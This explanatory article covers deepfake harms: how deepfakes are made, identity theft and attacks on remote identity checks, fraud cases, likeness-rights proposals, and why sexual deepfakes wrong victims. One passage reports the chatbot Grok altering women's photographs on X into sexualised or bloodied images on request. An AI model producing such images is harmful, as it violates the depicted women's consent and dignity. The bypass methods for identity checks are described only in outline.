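# Deepfake harms to individuals and businesses: identity theft, sexual imagery, fraud and reputational damage

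## What a deepfake is and how it can harm someone

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the kind of AI behind the technique, and "fake". It dates from November 2017, when a user of the discussion site Reddit posted pornographic videos with famous women's faces added. Three months later Reddit closed the forum that had formed around the videos, but people kept using the word and soon applied it to still images and audio too. The main harms to private people and companies are identity theft, sexual imagery made without consent, fraud and damage to reputation.

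Official definitions tend to be wider. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, includes any audio-visual content made or altered by AI that misrepresents someone or something, such as a fake photograph of a bombed street. The European Union's AI Act also covers objects, places and events. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a deepfake as content that AI materially helped to make and that is plausible enough to leave a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. This definition helps exclude minor edits, such as a phone brightening a photograph or smoothing a cheek, because they don't change what anyone appears to have done.

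A definition centred on a real person matches how most researchers use the word. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 papers and checked the doubtful cases by hand. They found that 95.3% of the papers involved putting one identity onto another, while 5.9% involved wholly invented people (a paper could fall under both). Deception figured in 94.7%, but a definition that requires it would miss the harm that gave deepfakes their name. Visitors to a forum named after fakes presumably knew the videos weren't real, and the women in them were harmed anyway. Intent to deceive should therefore not be part of the definition.

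### How people make them

The oldest method is the face swap. *FakeTracer* (2023) describes the 2017 version, which used a pair of neural networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The maker trained one encoder on the faces of two people, say Anna and Beth, and a separate decoder for each. Because both women's faces went through the same encoder, its numbers came to represent what the faces had in common, such as expression and the angle of the head, while each decoder supplied one woman's looks. The maker then put a frame of Anna through the encoder and Beth's decoder. This produced Beth's face with Anna's expression, which the maker could paste back into the video.

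*Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023) reports that early face swaps needed hundreds or even thousands of photographs of both people, and *OGAN* (2020) reports that training took several days on high-end graphics chips. Celebrities were the obvious subjects because few other people had that much public footage. Later developers trained their models on many faces in advance, so that a user could swap two faces that weren't in the training data. By 2022, commercial apps let people with no technical knowledge do this, according to *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022).

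Voice cloning went through a similar change. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces it from systems that stitched recorded fragments together, and needed a new database of recordings for each voice, to the neural systems of around 2018. Those needed far less speech but still had to be trained on each speaker. Current systems don't need that training. They reduce the speaker's characteristics in a short clip to a list of numbers, then read any typed text in that voice. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives the length of the clip as three to ten seconds. A related technique, voice conversion, changes one person's speech into another person's voice while keeping the words. Ofcom cites a safety technology firm's estimate that the cost of cloning a voice fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars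 within a year.

Voice clones often pass for the person they copy, but not always. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. A commercial system made the clones from clips of about 12 seconds. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same speaker in 59% of answers, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one person and 26% for recordings of two different people. By this measure, a clone is about three-quarters of the way from a stranger's voice to the person's own. For roughly one clone in four, most listeners thought they were hearing somebody else. These results only partly support the claim by Siwei Lyu, a co-author of the voice survey, in the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous* that cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold".

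A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it imitates. Sun and colleagues report a separate experiment in which listeners matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in the systems and tasks may explain much of the gap between 59% and 80%. Neither figure measures how often fraud succeeds, because most of Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the speaker, whereas a bookkeeper knows the director's voice and is distracted by the caller's urgent story.

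Image and video generators do not need an existing recording to alter. Most recent ones work by diffusion. During training, the developer gradually adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture that matches a typed description, a supplied photograph or both. Given a photograph of a real person, it can keep the face and generate everything else, such as a different room, a companion or a movement. It can also alter an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears undressed. This use of AI is called nudification, and tools for it have spread widely.

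Around 2018, making deepfakes was mostly laboratory work. Some tools could already "nudify" a picture or make a face move, but Ofcom rates them as technically complex. One early system could produce a talking head from a single image, but only after lengthy training on a large collection of videos. Lyu writes that anyone can now describe an idea, have a chatbot draft the script and get polished video with sound in minutes. He expects fraudsters to move from fixed clips to synthetic callers that respond live. The maker still needs a sample of the person, but one photograph or a voicemail greeting is often enough, so nearly anyone can be a target.

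### Three possible victims

Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 fraud in which a fraudster used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and a UK energy company in his group transferred $243,000. The fraud had three victims. The executive was the *depicted person*, whose voice the fraudster copied. Whoever at the UK company believed the call was the *deceived person*. The company was the *paying party*, which bore the loss. In other cases, one person fills two of these roles, or a role is empty.

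| Harm | Depicted person | Deceived person | Paying party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | Someone whose face or voice the thief borrows | A bank, employer or public office, or the software that checks identity for it | Usually the institution, sometimes the depicted person |
| Sexual deepfake | Always a real person, who has not consented | Nobody need be | Often nobody, unless blackmail follows |
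| Fraud | Typically a boss, a relative or a celebrity | Always someone, usually whoever sends the money | The deceived person, an employer, or a bank that refunds the loss |
| Reputational damage | A person, or someone who speaks for a company | Usually the audience | The depicted person or company, through lost work or custom |

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it depicts even when it deceives nobody. Ofcom gives the example of a female political candidate whose audience knows the images are fake, but whose reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy can still suffer. A sexual deepfake can also do harm when the maker sends it only to the woman it depicts. By contrast, a fraudulent deepfake must convince someone before any money moves, although the person it depicts may resent even a failed attempt.

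A deepfake can damage someone's reputation only if other people see or hear it, and usually they must also believe it. But as Ofcom's candidate shows, people can think less of someone after seeing a humiliating picture that they know is false.

Ofcom sorts deepfakes by purpose, into those that demean, defraud and disinform. It concedes that the categories overlap, since a blackmailer who threatens to publish a sexual deepfake demeans in order to extort. The scheme works well enough for a regulator deciding which countermeasure fits which content, but less well for counting victims. The "target" of a demeaning deepfake is the person shown, while the "target" of a defrauding one is the person fooled, so a total count of targets mixes two different groups of people.

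### Hard cases

In a well-known video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, somebody had slowed the footage at intervals, without using AI, so that she seemed to slur her words. Ofcom calls such fakes "cheapfakes" and, like the definition, distinguishes them from deepfakes. They may harm the person shown just as much, which is why some lawmakers ignore the distinction. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 uses the term "digital forgery", which covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made with AI or by any other technological means. That approach is sensible for a victim who wants a picture removed. The distinction matters only for judging what AI has changed. AI may have made some difference, since one experiment in the survey by Sun and colleagues found that people judged video deepfakes more accurate than cheapfakes and were more willing to share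 them.

Under the European Commission's (2026) July guidelines on the AI Act, a deepfake that is openly labelled is still a deepfake, and the label has no bearing on whether the content is legal. The maker need not have intended to deceive anyone, either. A label should prevent most frauds and lessen reputational damage in many cases, provided it stays attached when people share the clip. But it does little for someone shown undressed in a picture marked "AI-generated". The DEFIANCE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, addresses this with a clause under which an image that meets the bill's other tests counts as a forgery regardless of any label, disclosure or context.

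An invented face falls outside the definition because it depicts no real person. The European Commission takes a different view. The AI Act refers to "existing" persons, which the Commission's guidelines interpret to include anyone who could plausibly exist. That stretches the word "existing", but the Act's labelling rule is meant to prevent deception, and an invented face can deceive as well as a copied one. Ofcom notes that romance fraudsters build profiles around people who do not exist. Such a fraud is still a real AI-assisted crime, in which someone is deceived and someone loses money. The distinction is also hard to apply to actual complaints, since the person who sent the money seldom knows whether the face on the profile belonged to a real person.

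If an actor agrees to a digital double and the studio uses it to film a scene he never played, the result is still a deepfake. It realistically shows a real person doing something he did not do. The Commission also counts a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results as a deepfake. The person depicted has a grievance only if he did not agree to that use of his likeness. But a deepfake made with consent can still harm its audience. If the actor lets his double recommend a worthless investment, for example, the people who buy it lose their money.

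A fraudulent email written by AI and signed with the finance director's name is not a deepfake, because it has no image, video or sound, though a company may lose millions by it. The AI Act deals with text under a separate rule. Common usage is looser. Some of the papers that Liu and colleagues catalogued apply the word to machine-written text, and Ofcom defines deepfakes as audio-visual but lists AI-written scripts for grooming children among the things they make possible. Figures for "AI-enabled fraud" may therefore include email fraud that involves no deepfake.

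### Added loss

Fraudsters posed as executives and forged documents long before they had AI, so a crime that involved a deepfake might have caused some of the same financial loss without it. The *added loss* is the part that would not have happened without the deepfake.

Suppose a gang emails a forged payment request to 100 firms, and four of them pay £50,000 each. It then tries 100 similar firms, this time following each email with a call in the cloned voice of the firm's director, and seven pay £50,000 each. A newspaper could fairly report the second round as £350,000 of fraud involving deepfakes. But judging by the first round, the emails alone would have brought in about £200,000, so the calls added about £150,000.

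Even in this simple example, how much loss the clone added depends on what it is compared with. If the gang could have hired a good human mimic who would have persuaded five firms, the clone added only £100,000. But the example fixes the number of firms at 100, and a mimic can make only so many calls in a day. If cheap cloning lets the gang ring 1,000 firms, the clone can add a great deal of loss without being any more persuasive than the mimic. Real cases are harder to assess because only one of the two figures is known. The energy company sent $243,000, but nobody knows how much it would have sent to a human mimic.

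The same question applies to harm that isn't financial. Patient people could already use photo-editing software to paste a face onto a naked body, and some did. Ofcom points to children in the UK, the US and Spain who have used generative AI to make nude images of one another, which it says would have been difficult to imagine not long before. Few of those children would have had the skill or patience to do it by hand, so most of that harm probably wouldn't have happened without generative AI.

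## Identity theft with a copied face or voice

Identity theft is the use of another real person's identifying details, without authority, to obtain something or commit an offence. People also use the term more loosely, to cover a range of acts. A caller may imitate a daughter's voice to get money from her father. A thief may open a bank account with a stranger's passport and a deepfake of his face. A fraudster may create a *synthetic identity* by combining a real Social Security number with an invented name and a generated portrait. An advertiser may put an actor's likeness in a commercial without his consent. These acts harm different people, and not all of them are identity theft in law.

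### What counts in law

Under US federal law, a person commits aggravated identity theft by knowingly using, possessing or transferring another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority while committing certain felonies (GovInfo, *Aggravated identity theft*). The penalty is two years in prison on top of the sentence for the felony itself. Doyle (2023), in *Mandatory Minimum Sentencing*, a report for Congress, counts more than 60 qualifying felonies, including bank fraud and wire fraud. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.9 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, adds that the defendant must have known that the details belonged to a real person.

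A face or voice can be a means of identification under federal law. The definition starts with "any name or number" that can identify a specific individual, but its examples include a voice print and any "other unique physical representation". A thief who copies someone's face almost always uses their name too, so a defence lawyer would rarely gain by arguing that a video is neither a name nor a number.

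Opening a bank account with a stranger's passport and copied face is clearly identity theft, because the thief uses the stranger's details to commit bank fraud and knows the stranger is a real person.

The call to the father can also fit, since the caller uses the daughter's name and voice to commit wire fraud. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the crime to cases where the misuse of identity is at the heart of the fraud, as it is here. Most people would still call it an impersonation scam, and the difference matters to the daughter because, although her father has lost money, nobody has opened an account in her name and she has no debt to dispute.

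Using a synthetic identity is only sometimes identity theft. A fraudster who uses a Social Security number he knows belongs to a real child has committed aggravated identity theft against that child. If he made up every detail, he has lied to a bank and may go to prison, but he has not stolen anyone's identity.

Using an actor's likeness to sell something usually falls outside the crime because it doesn't involve a listed felony. In 2023, Tom Hanks warned that a dental-plan advertisement was using an AI version of him. His natural remedy was a civil claim under the *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. The scope of this right varies by US state.

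### How a remote identity check works

A customer who opens an account by phone normally photographs an identity document and then shows his face to the camera. Software checks that the document looks genuine and reads the details on it. A face-recognition model then converts the portrait on the document and the face on camera into lists of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. If the score passes the bank's threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest customers who have aged or grown a beard since the document photo was taken.

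Suppose the bank sets the threshold so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass by chance. A thief who holds up a stolen passport and shows his own face will almost certainly fail. But a thief with a deepfake shows the passport holder's face, which the comparison is designed to accept, and a better deepfake gets a higher score. The bank's protection therefore depends on a separate test, called *liveness detection*, which checks whether a live person was in front of the camera.

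In a *presentation attack*, the impostor shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. In an *injection attack*, the impostor replaces the camera's picture before it reaches the bank. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals feeding prepared video into the checking system in this way. Injected video lacks the signs of a presentation attack, such as the glare of a screen or the flatness of paper, so the bank has to establish that the pictures came from a real camera on a real device.

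The main international standard for testing liveness detection, ISO/IEC 30107, covers presentation attacks. A European specification for injection attacks followed only in 2024. A bank that buys a product certified to the older standard may therefore know little about how well it resists injection attacks.

Injection attacks and deepfakes also overlap only partly. According to CyberSec24, some criminals inject genuine photographs or videos stolen from the person they are impersonating, which involves no deepfake. Criminals can also use a deepfake without injection, by showing it to the camera on an ordinary screen.

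Some banks also recognise customers by voice. The customer repeats a set phrase or talks to an agent, and software turns the recording into a list of numbers called a voiceprint. On later calls, the software compares the caller's speech with that voiceprint. A voice clone poses the same problem as a copied face because it reproduces the features the software compares. An attacker might play the clone aloud near the phone, which is a presentation attack, or feed it straight into the call, which is an injection attack. In both cases the bank receives only sound, and telephone lines discard some of the detail that could reveal synthetic speech.

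The best-known failures of voice checks are journalists' tests. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by mimicking his voice, after several failed attempts. In 2023 Joseph Cox, then a reporter at Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and an AI clone of his voice. Few thieves sound as much like a customer as a twin does, but cloning lets people who sound nothing like the customer exploit the same weakness. Neither test shows how often criminals succeed, or whether an intruder could have moved money past the bank's other controls.

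### Accounts and loans

US banks were reporting suspected cases by 2024. In November of that year, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) sent financial institutions an alert about fraud schemes involving deepfakes. Banks must report suspicious activity, and those reports had increased. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's (2024) summary of them, fraudsters were using generative AI to get past identity checks cheaply and open accounts through which to funnel money. The alert is good evidence that banks saw a problem, but weaker evidence about deepfakes in particular, because banks were reporting suspicions rather than findings and FinCEN's term "deepfake media" includes machine-written text.

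Early in 2024, Hong Kong police said that fraudsters had used eight identity cards, which the owners had reported lost, to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. The fraudsters had used deepfakes to trick facial recognition at least 20 times. Police made six arrests in connection with such scams. If the true figure is close to 20, the fraudsters used deepfakes in about one in seven of the 144 loan applications and account registrations, and managed the rest with lost cards and other tricks.

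SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a Spanish case from August 2026 in which national police arrested a man over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people. The target was a company that issues digital certificates, which let their holders prove who they are online and sign documents with legal effect. A thief with a certificate in another person's name could sign contracts as that person without showing a face again, which makes it more useful than access to a single account. During a live video check, the man's face-changing software briefly failed and the camera caught his own face. Investigators also found that he had used more than 320 phone lines, many of them registered under stolen identities. These are still allegations, and the figure of 38 counts attempts rather than certificates obtained.

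Evidence from the Netherlands is thinner. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* is an interview in which the founder of a deepfake-detection company discusses a fraudster who used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO. The figure may not be right, since it comes from someone who sells deepfake detection.

Other recent arrests involve AI and stolen identities without a copied face. In June 2026, Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026) reported an arrest over bank accounts and credit cards in dozens of citizens' names. The suspect allegedly used AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and the report mentions no altered face. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* reports that police in India accused two brothers of editing other people's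 identity documents with AI and taking out more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees. The lenders did not require physical verification, so edited documents were enough. Better defences against deepfakes alone would not have stopped either scheme.

Governments have mostly responded by telling banks to check customers more carefully. The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026) reports that India's home ministry urged financial institutions in June to immediately strengthen their checks on new customers.

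### Job applicants behind another face

The FBI warned in June 2022 that it was receiving complaints about people who applied for remote jobs with stolen personal details and used deepfakes, or what seemed to be faked voices, in interviews. Many of the jobs were in information technology, and some gave access to customers' data. Interviewers noticed that an applicant's lips did not match the speech, or heard a cough that did not appear on screen. In some cases, background checks showed that the applicant's details belonged to someone else.

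In 2025 Pindrop, an American company that sells tools to detect fake voices, described a candidate for an engineering job whom it called "Ivan X". A recruiter noticed that his expressions lagged slightly behind his words, and the company concluded that he was using a deepfake. He did not get the job. Pindrop had a commercial reason to publicise the case and was unusually well equipped to detect it.

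One impostor got a job with less deception than this. KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity. He passed a background check because the identity was real. He also passed four video interviews, in which interviewers thought he matched his application photograph, a stock picture altered with AI. The company's security staff noticed malware on his work laptop soon after he received it and cut off his access. KnowBe4 said that he had taken no data.

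The job applicant probably didn't need to look like the American whose name he used. A bank compares a customer's face with a passport photo, but an interviewer usually doesn't know what the real person looks like. A live face swap is more useful to someone who wants to apply to the same company twice or hide a face that investigators already know.

The largest case to reach sentencing mainly involved stolen names and hidden locations. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at 309 American companies. She had kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. That figure is income, not the employers' loss, since the workers often did the jobs. Her guilty plea included aggravated identity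 theft, which prosecutors could prove from the names without showing that anyone had altered a face.

### What the person copied goes through

People whose face or voice is copied usually learn of the theft late and by accident. Bureau of AI reports that the Indian case came to light when a man in Delhi found that loans from lenders he had never dealt with were recorded against his tax number and had lowered his credit score. Investigators have identified around 50 people, all named Gaurav, whose documents the brothers may have misused.

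The harm to the victim depends on how the thief used the identity. A fraudulent loan leaves a debt in the victim's name, and a lender that pursues him for it may be acting in good faith. An account used to move stolen money can be worse, because it makes the victim look like a money launderer. A bank may then freeze accounts in his name, including the genuine one that receives his salary. When an impostor takes a job, the employer reports the wages to the tax office under the stolen name, as happened in the Arizona case. This can leave the victim with a tax record for work he never did.

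He then has to prove that he didn't make the application. With a forged paper application, he could point to a signature that wasn't his. After a deepfake, the bank has stronger evidence against him, because it holds a recording of what looks like his face beside his passport and a log of a passed liveness test. He may need phone records or travel documents to show that he was somewhere else, and he may need to persuade each lender separately. Under US law, a victim with an identity theft report and proof of identity can require a credit bureau to block the fraudulent entries within four business days, but the law doesn't restore a mortgage he lost in the meantime.

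A password is useful because it is secret and replaceable, but a face is neither. People show their faces to everyone they meet, and very likely to anyone who visits their employer's website. A bank can replace a stolen password so that the old one stops working, but if thieves copy a face, the bank can only stop relying on that face or ask for something else as well.

Some systems limit the damage from stolen face data by scrambling the list of numbers that represents a face before storing it. If hackers steal the list, the company can cancel it and create a new one from the same face. This doesn't prevent deepfakes or voice cloning, because someone can fake a face from photographs, or clone a voice, without the stored data. Banks can safely use faces and voices to identify customers only if they assume that criminals already have copies.

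### A right in one's own likeness

Fraud laws can punish the thief if police find him, but they don't give the person he copied a general right to control the copy. Copyright usually doesn't help, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Several governments have therefore considered giving everyone a right in their own likeness.

Denmark's proposal has gone furthest in Europe. In June 2025, nine parties agreed to amend the Copyright Act because fakes spread quickly online and almost anyone can now copy a performer's voice and appearance, according to the text published by the culture ministry, Kulturministeriet. The resulting draft, described in IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), would prohibit publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. It would also give performers a right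 against imitations of their performances.

The practical argument for such a right is that it would make fakes easier to remove. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing on the Danish plan (2026) notes that under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who ask a platform to take something down must explain why it is illegal. They may currently have to argue defamation, privacy or data protection, all of which have complications. A likeness right would let them show only that the video is a realistic imitation and that they did not consent. They would not have to prove that it cost them money or damaged their reputation.

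According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), somebody turned a photograph from culture minister Zenia Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive to see her face and body manipulated, even though a label at the end called the video satire.

Her example also shows why critics worry. A fake of a minister speaking may be an intrusion, a joke, a political argument or all three. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". The Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a written question to the minister, raised Justitia's concern in parliament and also asked for actual cases of deepfakes threatening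 Danish democracy. A satirist could believe that his video is exempt and find out from a judge that it isn't. According to B.T., Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. That is reasonable for cases that reach a court, but a platform will decide most complaints long before then, and it has little to lose by deleting a lawful joke.

Other critics share the aim but object to using copyright. Copyright encourages people to make and license creative work, whereas the Danish rule aims to stop people sharing deepfakes. The legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz made this criticism of Danish and Dutch bills, and the Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 26* put it to the minister. According to Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026), the Commission raised a similar objection in February 2026 and pointed out a possible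 conflict with the AI Act. Part of the Danish draft protects performers only where people might confuse the imitation with the real thing, so labelling the imitation, as the AI Act requires, could remove the protection.

Communia, which campaigns for a wider public domain, wants Denmark to create a general *personality right* instead, based on dignity and self-determination. That would suit a private person better than a right designed for songs and films, but judges would still have to decide which satirical imitations the public is entitled to see. IP Helpdesk explains that French criminal law covers AI-generated images or words of a person who hasn't consented, but only if it is neither obvious nor stated that they are artificial. Satirists can therefore stay within that law by labelling their imitations. The French rule would also have given Stampe less protection if the label on her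 video was clear.

In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would create a federal right in one's voice and visual likeness, which heirs could keep for up to 70 years after death. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that platforms would remove lawful material anyway, because leaving up an unlawful replica could expose them to damages. Supporters include performers' unions and record companies, whose members and artists have the most valuable likenesses to license. The right to sell a replica is worth little to a private person, and she could sign away the use of her face in a badly explained contract.

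None of these rights would do much about stolen accounts. The Danish draft covers imitations that someone makes public, but a thief who sends a copied face to a bank shows it to nobody else. He is already committing a serious crime, so a civil claim is unlikely to deter him. A likeness right is mainly useful against advertisers and platforms that leave a fake online.

The Danish law has been delayed more than once. Communia gave the expected starting date as 31 March 2026, and the later draft moved it to 1 July. Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the New Year. The bill keeps the disputed limit on satire, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). In Washington, senators reintroduced NO FAKES in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. Some American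 states have passed their own laws, including Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act has protected a person's voice, name and likeness since July 2024, including against AI imitations.

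## Why a fake sexual image injures a real person

A sexual deepfake reveals nothing true about the body of the person it depicts. A man who photographs his neighbour through her bathroom window learns what she looks like undressed, but if he runs her holiday snapshot through a nudification app, he sees a body the app made up. Yet Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, report that victims describe deepfakes as feeling like "real images" that let others "see them naked".

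Most philosophers and lawyers who write about the subject think that the man wrongs his neighbour in both cases, at least if he shows the picture to anyone, but they disagree about why. The reason affects which images count as wrongful. If the wrong is deceiving viewers, for instance, it is hard to object to a picture that everyone knows is fake.

### Is it an invasion of privacy?

On a common view, people invade someone's privacy by intruding on a private place or revealing a private fact. A man who uses an app to turn his neighbour's snapshot into a fake nude has done neither, since she posted the snapshot herself and the naked body isn't hers. Benn (2025) accepts this reasoning in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*. She grants that the picture may feel like a violation, but thinks the invasion of privacy is only simulated and the real wrong must be something else.

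Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues that information is private because of its subject, whether or not it is true. He compares the subject to a gene, and true and false versions of the information to alleles, the different forms a gene can take. If a woman's naked appearance is private, so is every version of it, including false ones. English law already largely follows this approach. Keren-Paz also argues that if only true facts could be private, a woman suing over a nude picture might have to discuss in court how closely it resembled her, which is what she wanted to keep private.

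The practical argument is stronger than the comparison with genes. Someone who wrongly guesses a colleague's salary in front of the whole office is rude, but he hasn't disclosed her salary. A deepfake differs from a wrong guess mainly in its realism, which gives viewers the experience of looking at the person depicted and may be why victims talk about being seen.

### Consent and control

Benn thinks a sexual deepfake wrongs the person it depicts because that person did not consent to it. She argues that a couple secretly filmed having sex in a rented flat can object to the film even though they consented to the sex, so making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. An image can be *of* someone because it looks like her or because it derives from a photograph of her, and a deepfake usually meets both conditions. Adding sexual content to an ordinary picture turns it into pornography.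 The maker of a sexual deepfake therefore needs the person's consent, just as a photographer would.

The weakest step is the one from photographs to fakes. The hidden camera recorded the couple's actual bodies, and a critic could say that their consent was required because of this exposure. Benn replies that there is no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored image. Phones can apply a filter before the picture is taken, and a filter on a secretly taken nude photograph doesn't remove the need for consent. But this shows only that altering an image can't cancel an existing need for consent. To show that altering an image can create that need, she relies on the idea that a new context can make a picture pornographic. A nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe, for example, could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*.

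Kirkpatrick (2026) argues more broadly in *Deepfakes at face value* that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their face and voice, even when nothing else is at stake. He imagines a man who is owed £50, steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. The man gets only what he is owed, but he still wrongs the debtor by making a decision that wasn't his to make. Kirkpatrick then imagines someone recreating a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and a face swap. Viewers learn nothing new or false about the actor's work, yet the actor seems to have a complaint. Neither privacy nor defamation explains that complaint well, so this example is the best case for his claim.

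Sexual autonomy is the obvious explanation for why sexual deepfakes are worse than others. People have a much stronger claim to decide when and for whom they appear sexual than whether they appear to play tennis. Loss of control alone doesn't explain the difference, because someone who puts a man's face on a tennis player also uses his features without permission.

*Violation of my body* (2024) surveyed 315 US adults about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making them and opposed sharing them even more, especially when they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who seek out such material than of those who make or share it. Answers also varied with respondents' gender, their attitudes to sexual consent and their relationship to the imagined creator. Respondents might react differently to a real deepfake of themselves.

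### Equality and reputation

A third account is based on dignity and equality. On this view, turning someone into a sexual object for other people's use denies them the respect owed to a person. People who make sexual deepfakes mostly target women, who also tend to lose more standing than men when seen as sexual. A sexual deepfake therefore wrongs the woman it depicts and helps keep women in general unequal.

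Kirkpatrick objects that a rich, straight, white man would also have grounds to complain about a sexual deepfake of himself. He is right that inequality can't be the whole explanation, though the point about respect applies to the man too. Inequality better explains why thousands of such images, mostly of women, do more damage than the same number spread evenly across the population.

The simplest account is defamation, in which viewers believe that the woman did what the picture shows, think less of her and treat her worse. This explains how she could lose a job or a relationship because of a deepfake. But under English law, a statement about her is defamatory only if it would lower her in the eyes of "right-thinking people". Keren-Paz points out that right-thinking people might not think less of a woman for having sex. The law may then offer her no remedy for the prejudice of people who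 do. If she wins, the court has in effect endorsed the idea that having sex disgraces her.

Computer scientists have nevertheless concentrated on preventing deception. In *Position*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues reviewed highly cited technical research on deepfakes and found that it focused on checking authenticity and almost entirely ignored sexual deepfakes. A perfect detector would help a woman whose employer believed the picture was real, but it would do little for one whose classmates shared it knowing it was fake.

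### Labels, public figures and clothed images

The accounts give different answers in hard cases.

| Case | Control over one's likeness | Sexual autonomy | Dignity and equality | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as fake | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if it degrades her | Usually not wrong |
| Never shared | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed | Not wrong |
| Public figure | Wrong, but with more room for commentary | Wrong | Wrong, and may deter other women | Wrong if people believe it |
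| Sexualised but clothed | Wrong | Wrong if the edit is clearly sexual | Wrong if it degrades her | Often not wrong |

Keren-Paz argues that people who distribute intimate fakes should be liable even if the image is obviously fake or carries a disclaimer, whereas the defamation account implies that a clear label should remove most of the harm. He cites research by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, who found that people rated fake intimate images as harmful as real ones, and slightly more blameworthy. As he reports it, the finding isn't about labels, so it supports his argument only indirectly, but it suggests that most people don't think the harm depends on the picture being real.

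A label may also fail to fully protect the woman's reputation. Fisher (2026) argues in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* that realistic images affect viewers' emotions even when viewers know the images are fake. Keren-Paz cites a psychological experiment in which the statement "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as the statement that she did. A caption that says "fake" may likewise not undo the effect of a vivid picture.

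Public figures must tolerate considerable mockery, and many deepfakes of politicians are political comment. Keren-Paz tests his view on a rock concert leaflet that appeared on Facebook in 2015, before the term "deepfake" existed. It showed Ayelet Shaked, then a right-wing member of Israel's parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that somewhat resembled a swastika. He considers the armband a vile but fair attack, because people could honestly think her politics fascist and the accusation had nothing to do with her sex. But undressing her used her sex to humiliate her, and he argues that such images can deter women from entering politics.

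That distinction works for Shaked's leaflet, but it is harder to apply when sex is the subject of the criticism. A cartoonist might draw a politician in bed with a lobbyist, or draw an anti-pornography politician naked. Keren-Paz proposes liability for obvious fakes only "somewhat provisionally". A deepfake is easier to condemn than a cartoon because the cartoonist can make the same point without a realistic image of the politician's body.

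A sexualised edit may show no nudity at all. In January 2026, Fisher described the distress of women whose photographs the chatbot Grok had altered on the social media site X. Grok put some of them in bikinis or sexual positions and showed others covered in blood and bruises. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on X, takes its title from a similar request. Lawfare, in an interview with the researcher Elissa Redmiles, discusses consent as the test of whether an image is wrong. The amount of skin shown can't be the test, because many women post bikini photographs of themselves. If consent is the test, a compromising picture of a fully dressed woman can wrong her even though a nude photograph she chose to publish does not.

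But consent doesn't settle which edits are sexual. Benn would treat an image as pornography if its maker could reasonably expect most of the intended audience to use it for sexual arousal. That covers a bikini photograph reposted on a hard-core site, but may not cover one that a user of X requests to embarrass a woman in front of her followers. An account based on dignity handles the second case better, because the user means to humiliate her whether or not anyone finds the picture arousing.

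### The fantasy objection

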